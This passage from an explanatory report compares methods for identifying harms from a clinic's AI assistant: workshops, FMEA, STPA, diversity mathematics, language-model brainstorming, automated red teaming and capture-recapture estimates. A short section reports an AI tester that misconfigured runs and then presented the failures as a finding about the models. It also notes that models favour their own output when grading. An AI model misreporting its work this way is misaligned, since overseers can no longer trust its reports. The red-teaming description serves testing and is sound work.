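Potts and colleagues also compared both lists with earlier safety work at the service, which included investigations of past incidents, staff interviews and the minutes of its governance board. The incident investigations had identified communication with other healthcare services, particularly family doctors, as a key problem, but both workshops largely missed it. Neither group mentioned needle injuries, or that the electronic record could differ from the paper record that patients carry. The HFMEA group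 began to discuss how well patients understand their treatment, but largely dropped the subject because it didn't fit the procedure.

The diagram probably explains much of this. It covered only the tasks under the service's own control, so both groups stopped there. A third method that used the same diagram would probably have missed the same things. The clinics could easily make this mistake if their diagram ends when the assistant tells a patient to go to hospital, because nobody would then ask what the hospital staff know when the patient arrives.

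It is harder to say how much of the difference between the lists came from the methods. The HFMEA workshop took six hours, including lunch, while the SWIFT workshop took two, and the groups had different participants. With only one workshop for each method, nobody can separate these effects. The facilitators ran the SWIFT workshop first and might have carried ideas from it into the HFMEA workshop, but that would have made the lists more alike, so it can't explain the difference.

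### Two teams, one method

If the people account for much of the difference, two teams that use the same method should also produce different lists. *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010) tested this at two hospitals in the same English health trust. Two teams of seven used FMEA to study how the hospitals prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team held four 90-minute meetings.

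Each FMEA team listed 50 failures, and only 17 (34%) appeared on both lists. In the London study, 28% of the SWIFT entries and 22% of the HFMEA entries had a full match, and including partial matches raises these figures to 46% and 42%. So two teams using the same method, FMEA, disagreed about as much as the groups using SWIFT and HFMEA did.

This makes the London result weak evidence that SWIFT and FMEA find different things. The comparison doesn't show that the choice of method is unimportant, because the two studies covered different services and had different rules for matching. A better experiment would have at least two teams for each method, so that researchers could check whether findings overlap less between teams using different methods than between teams using the same one.

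Each hospital team's analysis reflected who was on the team. The team with a laboratory manager treated laboratory analysis as a separate step, while the team with four pharmacists included a pharmacy review twice. The teams agreed even less about which failures were important, and no failure appeared in both top fives. Both teams listed a dose given at the wrong time, but one scored it 100 and the other 576, on a scale that runs to 1,000.

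Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the teams' lists with three years of incident reports from the same trust. The teams had foreseen 13 of the 22 relevant incidents (59%). Of the nine they missed, seven were omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the reports. In the other two, a doctor prescribed the wrong route for the drug, such as by mouth instead of into a vein.

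The gap may partly reflect how the researchers matched the entries. It seems surprising that 14 health professionals would overlook something so ordinary, and both teams did list the drug being out of stock, which can lead to a missed dose. Incident reports are also incomplete. Shebl and colleagues cite research in which a hospital's reporting system picked up only about 6% of the adverse events found by a review of patients' records. The teams might have foreseen a larger or smaller share of the unreported incidents than of the reported ones.

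Shebl and colleagues suggest that teams consult audits and incident reports as well as their own experience. Doing so would probably have identified the omitted doses. As with the SWIFT checklist, each team should finish its own list before it opens the reports.

### FMEA against STPA

Rismani and colleagues (2024) explain that engineers developed STPA to catch new types of hazard that came with software and that methods such as FMEA missed. Few experiments have tested whether STPA does this.

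In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used FMEA, STPA and fault trees once, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, or the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. The researchers counted software safety requirements, which are statements of what the software must do or avoid to prevent an accident.

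| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the requirements | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Average share of the types of requirement | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Average time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

The students found about 36% more requirements with STPA than with FMEA and took about 23% longer. This is a good result for STPA, although the students had little experience with safety analysis and each method had only three trials.

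We can't tell from the experiment how much the methods overlap. The three shares in the first row add up to 100%. That would happen if no two groups found the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or if the researchers counted a requirement once for each group that found it. So a longer list from STPA could contain most of what FMEA found or very little of it.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a comparison by Leveson and colleagues, who applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and found hazards that the aviation industry's standard process had omitted, especially ones involving software, people and operations. Leveson developed STPA, so the same result from independent researchers would be more convincing.

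There seems to be only one direct comparison for AI. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both methods to a program that makes images from written descriptions. They looked at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters that block unsuitable words and pictures, and a filmmaker using the finished product. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, with comments from colleagues.

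FMEA produced 22, 14 and 11 failure modes for the three stages, and STPA produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions, for a total of 47 each. Some entries were the same. For example, both analyses found that a filter for removing foreign words from the training data might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so artists from those groups might find the program less useful.

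STPA also found possible communication problems between teams. The people who set the ethical and legal requirements for the data might send them too late for the product team to build the necessary filters. The product team might also never learn what the filter on finished images was blocking. The FMEA followed the data from one processing step to the next, and those steps did not include people sending each other requirements.

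This fits the theory that STPA is better at finding coordination problems, but it is a single case. Having the same person do both analyses removed the differences between teams that complicate the hospital studies, but that person would have remembered one list while writing the other. Rismani and colleagues did not count how many entries the lists had in common, so the overlap between FMEA and STPA on an AI system is still unknown.

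*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares STPA with DeepSTPA, an extension it proposes for systems that learn from data. DeepSTPA found more hazards and took longer. The paper calls this unsurprising because DeepSTPA examines more control actions, including those during development.

### When does a second method help?

In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) worked out when adding a different method is better than repeating the same one. They were writing about software faults, but the mathematics is simple and quite general.

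Let *a*(*i*) be the probability that one use of method A misses fault *i*, and *b*(*i*) the same for method B. Write E[*a*] for the average of *a*(*i*) over all the faults, which is the probability that A misses a fault chosen at random. Suppose that the people using A and B work separately, so that for any particular fault, one missing it has no effect on whether the other does. Both then miss fault *i* with probability *a*(*i*) × *b*(*i*), and the share of all faults that both miss is the average of these products:

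E[*ab*] = E[*a*]E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if faults that are hard to find with A also tend to be hard to find with B, and negative if they tend to be easy to find with B. In a shared blind spot, *a*(*i*) and *b*(*i*) are both close to 1, which raises the covariance.

If a second team repeats method A instead, *a* takes the place of *b*:

E[*a*²] = E[*a*]² + Var(*a*)

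The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every fault is equally hard to find. Repeating a method therefore almost always finds fewer faults than you would expect from its average success rate. A fault that one team missed is probably hard to find with that method, so the next team is likely to miss it too. The formula for usability problems was too optimistic for the same reason.

Suppose that half of the possible harms from the clinics' assistant come from a part failing and half from parts interacting. A team using FMEA misses 20% of the failures and 80% of the interactions, and a team using STPA does the opposite. Each team alone misses half of everything. The table shows what two teams would miss:

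| Methods | Failures missed | Interactions missed | All harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA twice | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 34% |
| STPA twice | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 34% |
| One of each | 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% | 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% | 16% |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Repetition is worse because the variance of 0.09 raises this to 34%, and the mixture is better because the covariance of −0.09 lowers it to 16%.

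Littlewood and colleagues prove that if repeating A would leave as many faults as repeating B, using one of each is better than either. The proof depends on the fact that a square can't be negative. The average of (*a* − *b*)² is E[*a*²] + E[*b*²] − 2E[*ab*], so:

E[*ab*] ≤ (E[*a*²] + E[*b*²]) / 2

Using each method once never leaves more faults than the average of using one method twice and using the other twice. Only repeating the better method can beat this mixture. The mixture gains more when the average of (*a* − *b*)² is larger, and Littlewood and colleagues use this quantity to measure how diverse two methods are.

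### The railway experiment

They illustrate the theory with an experiment on railway signalling. The experimenters planted eight faults in each of two simulated programs, chosen from faults they had seen at real signalling contractors. Of the students whose results they used, 27 looked for the faults by checking the code and 36 by testing how the program behaved. For each fault, the share of checkers who missed it is an estimate of *a*(*i*), and the share of testers who missed it is an estimate of *b*(*i*).

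The two groups had trouble with different faults. One fault got past 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers, while another got past 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers. On average, a checker missed 42.6% of the faults and a tester missed 48.3%. Using the results for both programs together, Littlewood and colleagues calculated what two people would leave undetected:

| Pair | Faults left |
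|---|---|
| Two checkers | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 30.6% |
| One checker and one tester | 18.9% |

If the two methods had been independent, the mixed pair would have left 20.6% undetected. The covariance is slightly negative, about −0.017. So a manager who already had one checker would do better to add a tester than a second checker, even though the testers were worse on average.

A mixed pair can do better than two checkers even when the covariance isn't negative. In one of the two programs it was slightly positive, and the mixed pair still left fewer faults (19.9% against 23.5%). But these figures were calculated from individual results on 16 faults, not from observing actual pairs, and all of the searchers were students.

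Littlewood and colleagues also describe a case in which repeating one method works better than mixing two. Four of the 16 faults involved the labels for trains' routes, and testers were much better than checkers at finding these. They calculate that in a new program where half the faults were of this kind, two testers would miss 19.2% of the faults and a mixed pair 19.4%. The calculation uses the average difficulty of each class of fault and ignores differences within the class, which, as they point out elsewhere in the paper, makes repetition look better than it is. Reweighting their figures for the individual faults gives 23.4% for two testers and 19.5% for the mixed pair, so the mixed pair would do better in this case too.

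Repeating one method can still find more harms than combining two if that method is much stronger. Suppose a team using FMEA misses 10% of failures and 30% of interactions, while a quick brainstorm misses 80% and 40%. Two FMEA teams would together miss 5% of all harms, while an FMEA team and a brainstorm would miss 10%. The covariance between the two methods' miss rates is negative because the brainstorm is weakest where FMEA is strongest, but the brainstorm misses too many harms for the combination to do better.

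### From software faults to harms

The algebra applies to anything that separate teams search for, including harms. It gives the clinics good reason to expect a second HAZOP to add less than the first, and to prefer a second method that is good at finding the harms HAZOP tends to miss. But they would have great difficulty estimating the numbers to put into it.

The railway experimenters had planted all 16 faults, so they could count a fault even if almost everybody missed it. The clinics have no complete list of harms, so a harm that every team misses doesn't appear in anyone's results. An estimate of the covariance therefore leaves out the harms that would raise it. Suppose that 20 of every 100 harms can't be found by any team, and the other 80 behave like those in the FMEA and STPA example. The mixed pair would then miss 0.8 × 16% + 20%, or about 33%, of all harms, but an estimate based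 only on the other 80 would still be 16%.

A partial remedy is to use past incidents as the planted faults. The clinics could choose 20 little-known incidents at other organisations, describe each system as it was before the incident, and see which incidents each team foresees. The comparison with the antibiotic reports was a small test of this kind. Such tests would favour methods good at finding the sort of harm people report.

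Matching is also less certain for harms than for program faults, which are the same no matter who finds them. Two descriptions of a harm may only partly agree. In the London study, the overlap for SWIFT is 28% if partial matches are excluded and 46% if they are counted, and a covariance calculated from those lists would also depend on that choice.

Some harms are also far worse than others. In a second version of their model, Littlewood and colleagues weight each fault by how often it makes the program fail, and the same results hold. The clinics could weight each harm by its likelihood and severity, but they don't have reliable figures for either while they are still searching. The hospital teams didn't have reliable figures either. Their scores for the same failure could differ more than fivefold.

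Finally, the planted faults stayed the same throughout the experiment, but an update can change which mistakes the assistant makes. Littlewood and colleagues suggest measuring how well each method finds each class of fault, then weighting the results by the mix of classes in a new program. For AI, the classes could be technical failure, human error and misuse. None of the comparisons of SWIFT, FMEA and STPA described here provides the figures needed to do this.

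Until someone measures them, the clinics can at least choose methods that start from different material. SWIFT and HFMEA have quite different procedures, but in London both started from the same diagram and covered only what it showed. An FMEA of the assistant's jobs and a morning of interviews in the waiting room have much less in common, so they are less likely to miss the same harms.

Staff time should also affect the choice of method. A two-hour SWIFT workshop for five people takes ten hours of staff time, while the HFMEA workshop took 27.5, excluding lunch. The London service could have used those hours to hold nearly three SWIFT workshops, each with different people, but it isn't known which approach would have found more. If the clinics hold several SWIFT workshops, they could give the task diagram to only one group and ask another to start from a list of the family doctors, pharmacies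 and hospitals that their patients also use.

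## How well can AI models find potential harms themselves?

Another SWIFT workshop would take ten hours of the clinics' staff time. A language model can list harms in minutes, and its training text covers more medicine, law and crime than anyone on the staff knows. Researchers have tried using models for many of the tasks described so far, from writing scenarios to filling in STPA tables. The lists are usually sensible, but it is harder to show that they contain harms people would have missed.

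### A story for every cell

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) described an early way to use a model to find potential harms. The user describes an AI system and where it will run, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, suggests who could be affected. The user then lists ways the system could fail, such as missing a case or raising a false alarm. The program pairs each group of people with each failure and starts a short story for each pair. For the clinics, one might read: "You are the Sunday nurse. The assistant marks a routine message as urgent. You may be harmed because..." GPT-3 and paid online workers complete the sentence, and people sort the answers.

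The researchers tried this on five imagined systems and collected 4,113 answers. Only 7% were nonsense or described no harm, and the online workers wrote most of those. The table shows how many different kinds of harm each source found, on average, for each group of people affected:

| System | Online workers | GPT-3 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening staff messages | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| Moderating online posts | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
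| Diagnosing disease | 8.2 | 7.6 | 11.0 |
| Hiring | 11.1 | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| Approving loans | 9.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 |

Using both sources always found more than using either alone, but the last column draws on six answers per cell rather than three. Six answers from GPT-3 alone might have closed part of the gap. The sources did differ in content, though, with the workers writing more about legal trouble and damaged reputations and GPT-3 writing more about poor service and lost opportunities.

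Every story begins with the system misbehaving, so the grid is poorly suited to harms like the elderly man's, where the assistant answers correctly. The grid did produce some examples of misuse, including one in which someone sends abusive emails from a colleague's account to get the colleague fired.

These figures are out of date, but later tools still use the approach. *RiskLens* (2026) describes two of them. Farsight shows developers reports of similar incidents while they are still writing a prompt, and lets them explore and edit possible harms. ExploreGen lists possible uses of a technology and classifies them by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act.

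### What newer models have done

Some of the clearest evidence that models can help comes from research on privacy. In *Privy* (2025), practitioners assessed the privacy risks of AI product ideas with either a language model's help or a template. Privacy experts rated the risk identification significantly higher when the practitioners had used the model. The study tested people working with a model, so it doesn't show how well the model would do alone.

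Models are well suited to STPA because much of it is repetitive. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy when tested on real analyses by engineers and researchers. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates four slots for every control action, one for each way it could be unsafe. To keep the model from skipping cases, the tool requires it to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. With models from five companies, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

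Results depend heavily on the model. Tetteh and colleagues also had their tool analyse its own design, to see whether it would arrive at the 29 safety principles they had set for it. A pair of models led by Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 26 of them, and a weaker pair recovered 15. The scoring program looked for particular wording, so these counts show how many principles came up but don't measure whether the analysis was sound. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) compared how well risk scenarios from 23 models matched real incidents at one AI system, and also found substantial differences. A team that was disappointed by a model last year therefore has reason to try a current one.

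How a team prompts a model also affects the risks it finds. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) studied a companion chatbot. They began with roles such as designer and regulator, and asked a model playing each role to name other people the chatbot would affect. Copies of the model then played all these people and passed risks to one another through a network. The researchers ranked risks higher if they came from roles that connected otherwise separate groups. On a five-point scale, the resulting risks scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty than those from a single model, and were no less plausible or severe. This is a large improvement over simpler prompting, but it doesn't show an improvement over people.

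### Longer or better?

The length of a model's list of harms means little, because the model can always add another hundred entries. Most evaluations measure whether entries are plausible, which is also an easy test to pass. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, 45 workers gave 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility to 450 of the scenarios that gpt-4o-mini, a small model, had written about their jobs. "The assistant gives a patient wrong advice" would probably score well too, even though the clinics already have it on their list.

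New harms are hard to count because a model can describe one event in many ways. An early version of Tetteh and colleagues' tool reported total disagreement between two analyses because the analyses used different names for the same controllers. Models that judge whether descriptions match can make similar mistakes. In *EMBGuard* (2026), one description was of a paper wrapper caught in a hair straightener, and another was of the straightener lying on a paper document. People recognised the same fire risk in both, but GPT-4o treated them as different hazards.

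Other measures penalise novelty. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) scores invented accidents by their similarity to real ones, and acknowledges that a plausible accident may resemble nothing on record. Tests that use well-known cases may instead reward memorisation. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), which deals with medical devices, warns that published case studies may already be in a model's training data. For example, a model that appears to predict Air Canada's refund dispute may be repeating an account it was trained on.

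For the clinics, a more useful measure is the staff time spent per new event. Suppose a model lists 300 events and a nurse spends two minutes reviewing each, or ten hours in all. If most are duplicates or already on the clinics' list, and 15 are new and credible, that is 40 minutes of review for each of the 15. This may still be worthwhile, but the clinics should include those ten hours when they compare the model with a workshop. Some of the professionals Buçinca and colleagues interviewed worried that the tool replaces the work of thinking up harms with the work of reviewing them.

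### The same gaps, many times over

Running one model ten times has the same drawback as repeating one method, because harms that are hard to find in one run are still hard to find in the next. Using different models may help less than one would hope. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models and human experts looked for limitations in research on microbes and cancer. The models, which included GPT-5 and two versions of Gemini, tended to emphasise the same limitations, while the experts generally named different, complementary ones.

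The same comparison also gives a good reason to use models. GPT-5 caught only one of the four errors in the presentation of results that the human evaluator had found, but it found three others that the human had missed, so the two together would have found more errors than either alone.

A model told to play ten different people may not search for harms in ten independent ways. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), models playing different experts estimated probabilities for a ransomware attack. Their estimates were close to those of human experts, but the paper cautions that the simulated experts may have agreed with each other partly because they were less diverse. The study tested estimation, and the results could be different for a search for harms.

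More recent models still show some of these habits. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Finding harms was not one of the tasks, but a first attempt at listing harms usually produces the obvious ones. After getting the first list, the clinics could ask for twenty events that have nothing in common with it, then do the same again.

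Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let a model decide which entries stay on the list, particularly if it wrote some of them. A judge from another company may be lenient too. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, a model from a different family gave the scenarios an average of 4.81 for plausibility. It rated every scenario and the workers rated only a sample, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. The risk is greatest when a model examines a system built on itself. If the clinics' assistant reads *cucharada* as a teaspoon, the same model may find nothing wrong when it checks that answer.

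The information available to a model also limits the harms it can find. *LITMUS* (2026) uses scientific literature to identify the risks of a particular use of a language model, and works well for thoroughly documented risks but less well for those with little written about them. A current model's training probably covered greta and lead poisoning, but somebody would have to tell it that the finance office changes the care plan every January. If a single prompt included the ten-minute sign-out, the erasure of conversations and the advice on medicines, the model might well find the danger to the patient on warfarin, but the clinics would first have to collect those three decisions from three people.

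### Automated red teaming

A model can also look for harms by testing the system. One model, the attacker, gets a goal and writes a message. The system under test replies, and a grader, often another model, scores the reply. The attacker uses the score to write its next message, and the cycle can run thousands of times overnight. OpenAI reports that its testing of GPT-6 Astra included "automated evaluations with our internal red-teaming attackers".

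This is a good way to find out whether a known event can happen and which wordings cause it. Zhou and colleagues argue that it is much less suited to finding unfamiliar harms, because it depends on a threat model defined in advance. For example, if an attacker plays the former husband and the assistant correctly tells him about his ex-wife's next appointment, a grader that looks for rude, false or medically dangerous replies would give the reply a perfect score.

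If the grader instead knows about the husband and 300 of 10,000 conversations succeed, those 300 may all be the same request in different words. The clinics would then have found one event and 300 ways to reproduce it. The failed attempts are also worth reading, because an odd reply that didn't achieve the attacker's aim may suggest an event nobody had thought of.

Automated testers also need to be checked. In a pilot experiment described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a text budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported this as a key finding about the models. At the clinics, a similar tester might report that the assistant ignores patients with chest pain, when the replies were missing because the test connection had dropped. Letting the tester repeat the test could help. *A Society of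 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a twelve-week study in which AI research agents were reliable checkers when they ran the code but had few new ideas.

### Before or after people make their own list?

A model's list of harms may narrow people's thinking, as the shortened fault trees did in the car experiments. But Zhou and colleagues argue that people who start without a list use up their energy on obvious risks.

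Researchers tested their own list of risks, produced by a network of AI models, with 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries, in 11 teams. Each team used a Futures Wheel, in which people write a risk in the middle of a page, its consequences around it, and then the consequences of those. Some teams started from the models' list, and others from risks written by AI practitioners. The teams with the models' list identified more risks overall, including more that affect society as a whole.

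This is encouraging, but every team started with a list from either the models or the practitioners. The experiment shows that the models' list was the better starting point. It can't show whether either list was better than none, or which harms the teams would have named without reading a list first.

The quality of the examples seems to matter. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), AI practitioners listed harms, read stories about harm, then listed harms again. Those who read especially memorable stories spent much longer on the second list and named more varied kinds of harm. One participant thought of his wife's country while reading and added harms from stereotyping. Ordinary stories did not increase the number of harms people listed. A few memorable stories may therefore help a team more than the 300 entries a model could give it.

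Some of the nine professionals who tried AHA! wanted teams with no training to start with its list, while others wanted people to think for themselves first. All nine had brainstormed before they saw the list, and all still found plausible harms in it that they thought they would have missed. The clinics would therefore lose little by holding back the model's list, as with the SWIFT checklist, until the staff have run out of ideas. A team that can't get started could look at two or three examples.

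### What to hand over

The evidence is strongest for sorting risks into categories. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), a model and people each labelled companies' statements with 24 kinds of AI risk. On a scale where 1 means identical labels, the similarity between the model's labels and a person's was 0.51 to 0.76, compared with 0.48 to 0.64 between two people's. A model's mistakes can still matter. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* compared a model's labels with human ones and found that the model had put a system "used for a purpose unintended by its creators" under malicious use. At the clinics, that mistake would put the grandson with the consent form in the same group as the former husband.

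The clinics can also use a model to draft long, regular tables, such as those for the slots in STPA or the 140 prompts of a HAZOP, to make thousands of variations on a test, and to suggest further events once the staff have made their own list. Somebody who knows the clinics has to check what the model produces before anyone relies on it.

Current evidence doesn't support letting a model replace the waiting-room interviews, reject entries without human review, or decide that the search is complete. A better model could change some of this, so the clinics need a repeatable test. They can again use past incidents as planted faults, this time from the receptionist's unpublished log. After removing the patients' details, they can count how many of the mistakes a new model predicts. Staff who weren't there at the time can try the same exercise, which would show whether they and the model miss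 different mistakes.

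## How are the findings combined, and when can the search stop?

The clinics now have lists of harmful events from workshops, tables, interviews, past incidents and a language model. The lists partly overlap and vary in level of detail. Somebody has to combine them into one register that people will use, and decide when to stop adding to it. There is no accepted rule for when to stop. Potts and colleagues, who ran the two workshops at the London warfarin service, call it an open question how much risk analysis is enough.

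### An order of work

The clinics could proceed like this:

1. Agree on a provisional scope, and open a separate page for anything that falls outside it.
2. Let each group search with its own method and finish its list before it reads anyone else's.
3. Merge the statements that describe the same event.
4. Look for new events that arise when two entries occur together.
5. Record who found each event, by which method and on what assumptions.
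6. Read the separate page and decide whether the scope was too narrow.

The separate page is there because people drop good ideas that don't fit the procedure, as the HFMEA group in London did with patients' understanding of their treatment. Potts and colleagues advise teams to write down any issue that seems out of scope, never reject it, and regularly review whether the scope should change. At the clinics, a nurse might write, "What does the emergency department know about a patient the assistant sends there?" If two other groups write something similar, the scope should probably include the emergency department.

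Groups should note their sources as they go along, because after the merge nobody will remember who thought of what.

### Merging the lists

Here are eight of the clinics' events after a merge:

| Event | Found by |
|---|---|
| Nobody reads an urgent message over a holiday weekend | Scenario, SWIFT |
| The nurse skims an overfull queue and misses an emergency | Scenario, HAZOP |
| The assistant approves a tablespoon of medicine instead of a teaspoon | FMEA |
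| A man with diabetes keeps fasting for a scan that has moved | STPA |
| A former husband learns when his ex-wife's appointment is | Threat model |
| A husband stops his blood thinner because of a text meant for his wife | Interviews |
| A patient pays for a scan that her care plan no longer covers | Past incident |
| A cancelled biopsy turns out to be a real one, not test data | Past incident |

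Six of the eight events were each found by only one method. Dismissing them as guesses would be a mistake, because single finds are common even when everyone searches well. If five people each have a 30% chance of finding any given problem, about 43% of the problems they find will be on only one person's list. A manager can better judge an entry by whether it describes a plausible path to harm and whether someone can check its conditions. For example, the shared phone came up only in the interviews, but a technician can count shared numbers in an afternoon.

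The former husband's row does not include red teaming, even though a tester who played him would probably succeed. The tester's brief came from the threat model, so the test would confirm the event but would not be an independent discovery of it.

Deciding whether two entries describe the same event takes judgement. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome) describes a British defence project in which two companies competing for a contract each drew up their own list of hazards. Some entries matched almost word for word. "Exposure to excessive noise" and "High audible noise level" clearly meant much the same, although the second could also cover noise that reveals soldiers' position to an enemy. The hardest cases were single entries that corresponded to several on the other list. For example, one company wrote "Human error" where the other had listed a stressful working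 environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals.

The clinics will have the same trouble with the entry "the assistant gives a wrong dose", which could cover the tablespoon, the comma in "2,5 mg" and the phone that writes "fifteen" for "fifty". If they keep only the broad entry, nobody will test the comma, but if they keep only the three narrow ones, they may forget other ways to get a dose wrong. The simplest solution is to use the broad entry as a heading and keep the narrow ones underneath, each in its original words, so that anyone who disagrees with the merge can undo it.

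The result also depends on how people match findings. In *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* (Hornbæk and Frøkjær, 2008), 52 novices matched the same set of problems, each using one of four techniques. The techniques led to different numbers of unique problems and different groupings. One technique grouped problems by their solutions, which could mislead the clinics. Hiring a second nurse might prevent both the unread message and the overfull queue, but the two events have different causes and need different tests. In another article, Hornbæk treats matching as a way to make sense of problems, without assuming that a correct answer exists, which is a sensible approach for anyone compiling a register.

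It is less clear whether people should merge lists alone or together. In a study of eight novices, Hvannberg and Law's *Novice Evaluators' Behavior when Consolidating Usability Problems Individually or Collaboratively* found that pairs were more likely than individuals to merge or discard problems, and grew more confident as they did so. It also cites earlier research in which groups dropped 17% of the issues that their members had found individually. But in *Consolidation of usability problems with novice evaluators re-examined* (2020), 45 novices merged four lists, either alone or with a partner, and there was no significant difference between the two conditions. Either way, the clinics can avoid the worst outcome, losing entries, by forbidding anyone to discard them during the merge. People can mark doubtful entries and decide about them later.

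### Looking for combinations

Whoever merges the lists is often the first person to read all of them, so they are well placed to notice events that no single group could see. Sixty events form 1,770 pairs, which is too many to check, but if eight of the events involve the calendar, those eight form only 28 pairs.

Two of those eight might be the man who fasts for a scan that has moved and the woman who gets a text about her blood thinner. In the first, a receptionist changes an appointment and nobody updates the instruction that went with it. In the second, the instruction is to stop taking a medicine. Together they suggest a third event:

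> The clinics' assistant texts a woman to stop taking her blood thinner five days before an operation. The next day, a receptionist postpones the operation by three weeks. Nobody tells the woman to start taking the tablets again. A clot forms, and she has a stroke.

STPA revealed one half of this event, and a conversation in a waiting room led to the discovery of the other. For each pair of events, it helps to ask whether one creates a condition that makes the other possible or worse.

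### Estimating how much is missing

Two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many events nobody has found. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. To estimate how many deer live in a forest, biologists catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of all the deer.

Suppose one team lists *n*₁ events, another lists *n*₂, and *m* events are on both lists. The first team found *m*/*n*₂ of the second team's events. If it also found that share of all *N* events, then *n*₁/*N* = *m*/*n*₂, and the estimated total is:

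*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Caseley and colleagues applied this formula to the defence project. One safety auditor compared the two companies' lists halfway through the assessment phase, and another did so at the end without seeing the first auditor's results. The table also includes the estimate that Potts and colleagues made for the warfarin service:

| Comparison | First list | Second list | In common | Found together | Estimated total |
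|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence project, halfway | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 84 |
| Defence project, end | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 47 |
| Warfarin service | 61 | 72 | about 23 | about 110 | 190 |

Halfway through, the companies appeared to be missing 20 hazards between them, and by the end only one. Better searching doesn't explain all of this drop. The halfway lists included optional features that the customer later abandoned, and excluding these lowers the estimated total from 84 to about 68. The second auditor may also have been more generous about what counted as a match. Both companies used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects, so they could easily have missed the same hazards, and hazards that neither company can find don't affect the estimate.

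Caseley and colleagues acknowledge that the formula assumes independent searches and recommend using such measures cautiously. The comparison was useful even without an estimate because each company had listed hazards that the other had not, such as excessive vibration on one list and inadequate ventilation on the other. The Ministry of Defence told the winning company about some of the hazards it might have missed.

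The figure of 190 for the warfarin service is even less certain. Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half a match and used a version of the formula that the statistician Douglas Chapman devised for small samples:

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

This gives about 250 to 265 risks if only full matches count, and about 145 to 155 if every partial match counts as a full one. A decision about wording therefore changes the estimate by roughly 100 risks. Both workshops also used the same diagram, so even the highest figure probably leaves out many of the risks that the diagram didn't cover.

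Software engineers have tested capture-recapture on documents with known defects. Briand, El Emam and colleagues used inspections by professionals at NASA in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (1997). The method usually underestimated the number of defects, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best versions, which allow for some defects being harder to find, had a median error of 5% to 16%.

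El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, were more optimistic about small teams. In their simulations, Chapman's formula led to better decisions about whether to reinspect a document than the usual practice of never reinspecting. The two findings are compatible because an estimate can be too inaccurate to publish but still useful for deciding whether to reinspect.

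### Why better searches can look worse

A made-up example shows how wrong the formula can be. Suppose there are 80 possible events, 40 in each of two groups. Two methods each have a 60% chance of finding any event in the first group and a 10% chance for the second. On average, each method finds 40 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.1 = 28 events, and 40 × 0.6² + 40 × 0.1² = 14.8 events are on both lists.

Now suppose the second method has the opposite strengths, with a 10% chance of finding each event in the first group and a 60% chance for each in the second. It still finds 28 events, but the overlap falls to 40 × 0.6 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 4.8.

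| | Found together | Formula's total | Formula's remainder | True remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same strengths | 41 | 53 | 12 | 39 |
| Opposite strengths | 51 | 163 | 112 | 29 |

The methods with opposite strengths find ten more events, but the formula makes their search look far less complete. A manager who trusted the formula would extend that search and stop the one that found fewer events.

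The error depends on the covariance in Littlewood's model. The estimate is too low when both methods tend to miss the same events and too high when they tend to miss different ones. Two similar teams using the same method will therefore tend to get an estimate that is too low, which fits what Briand and colleagues found.

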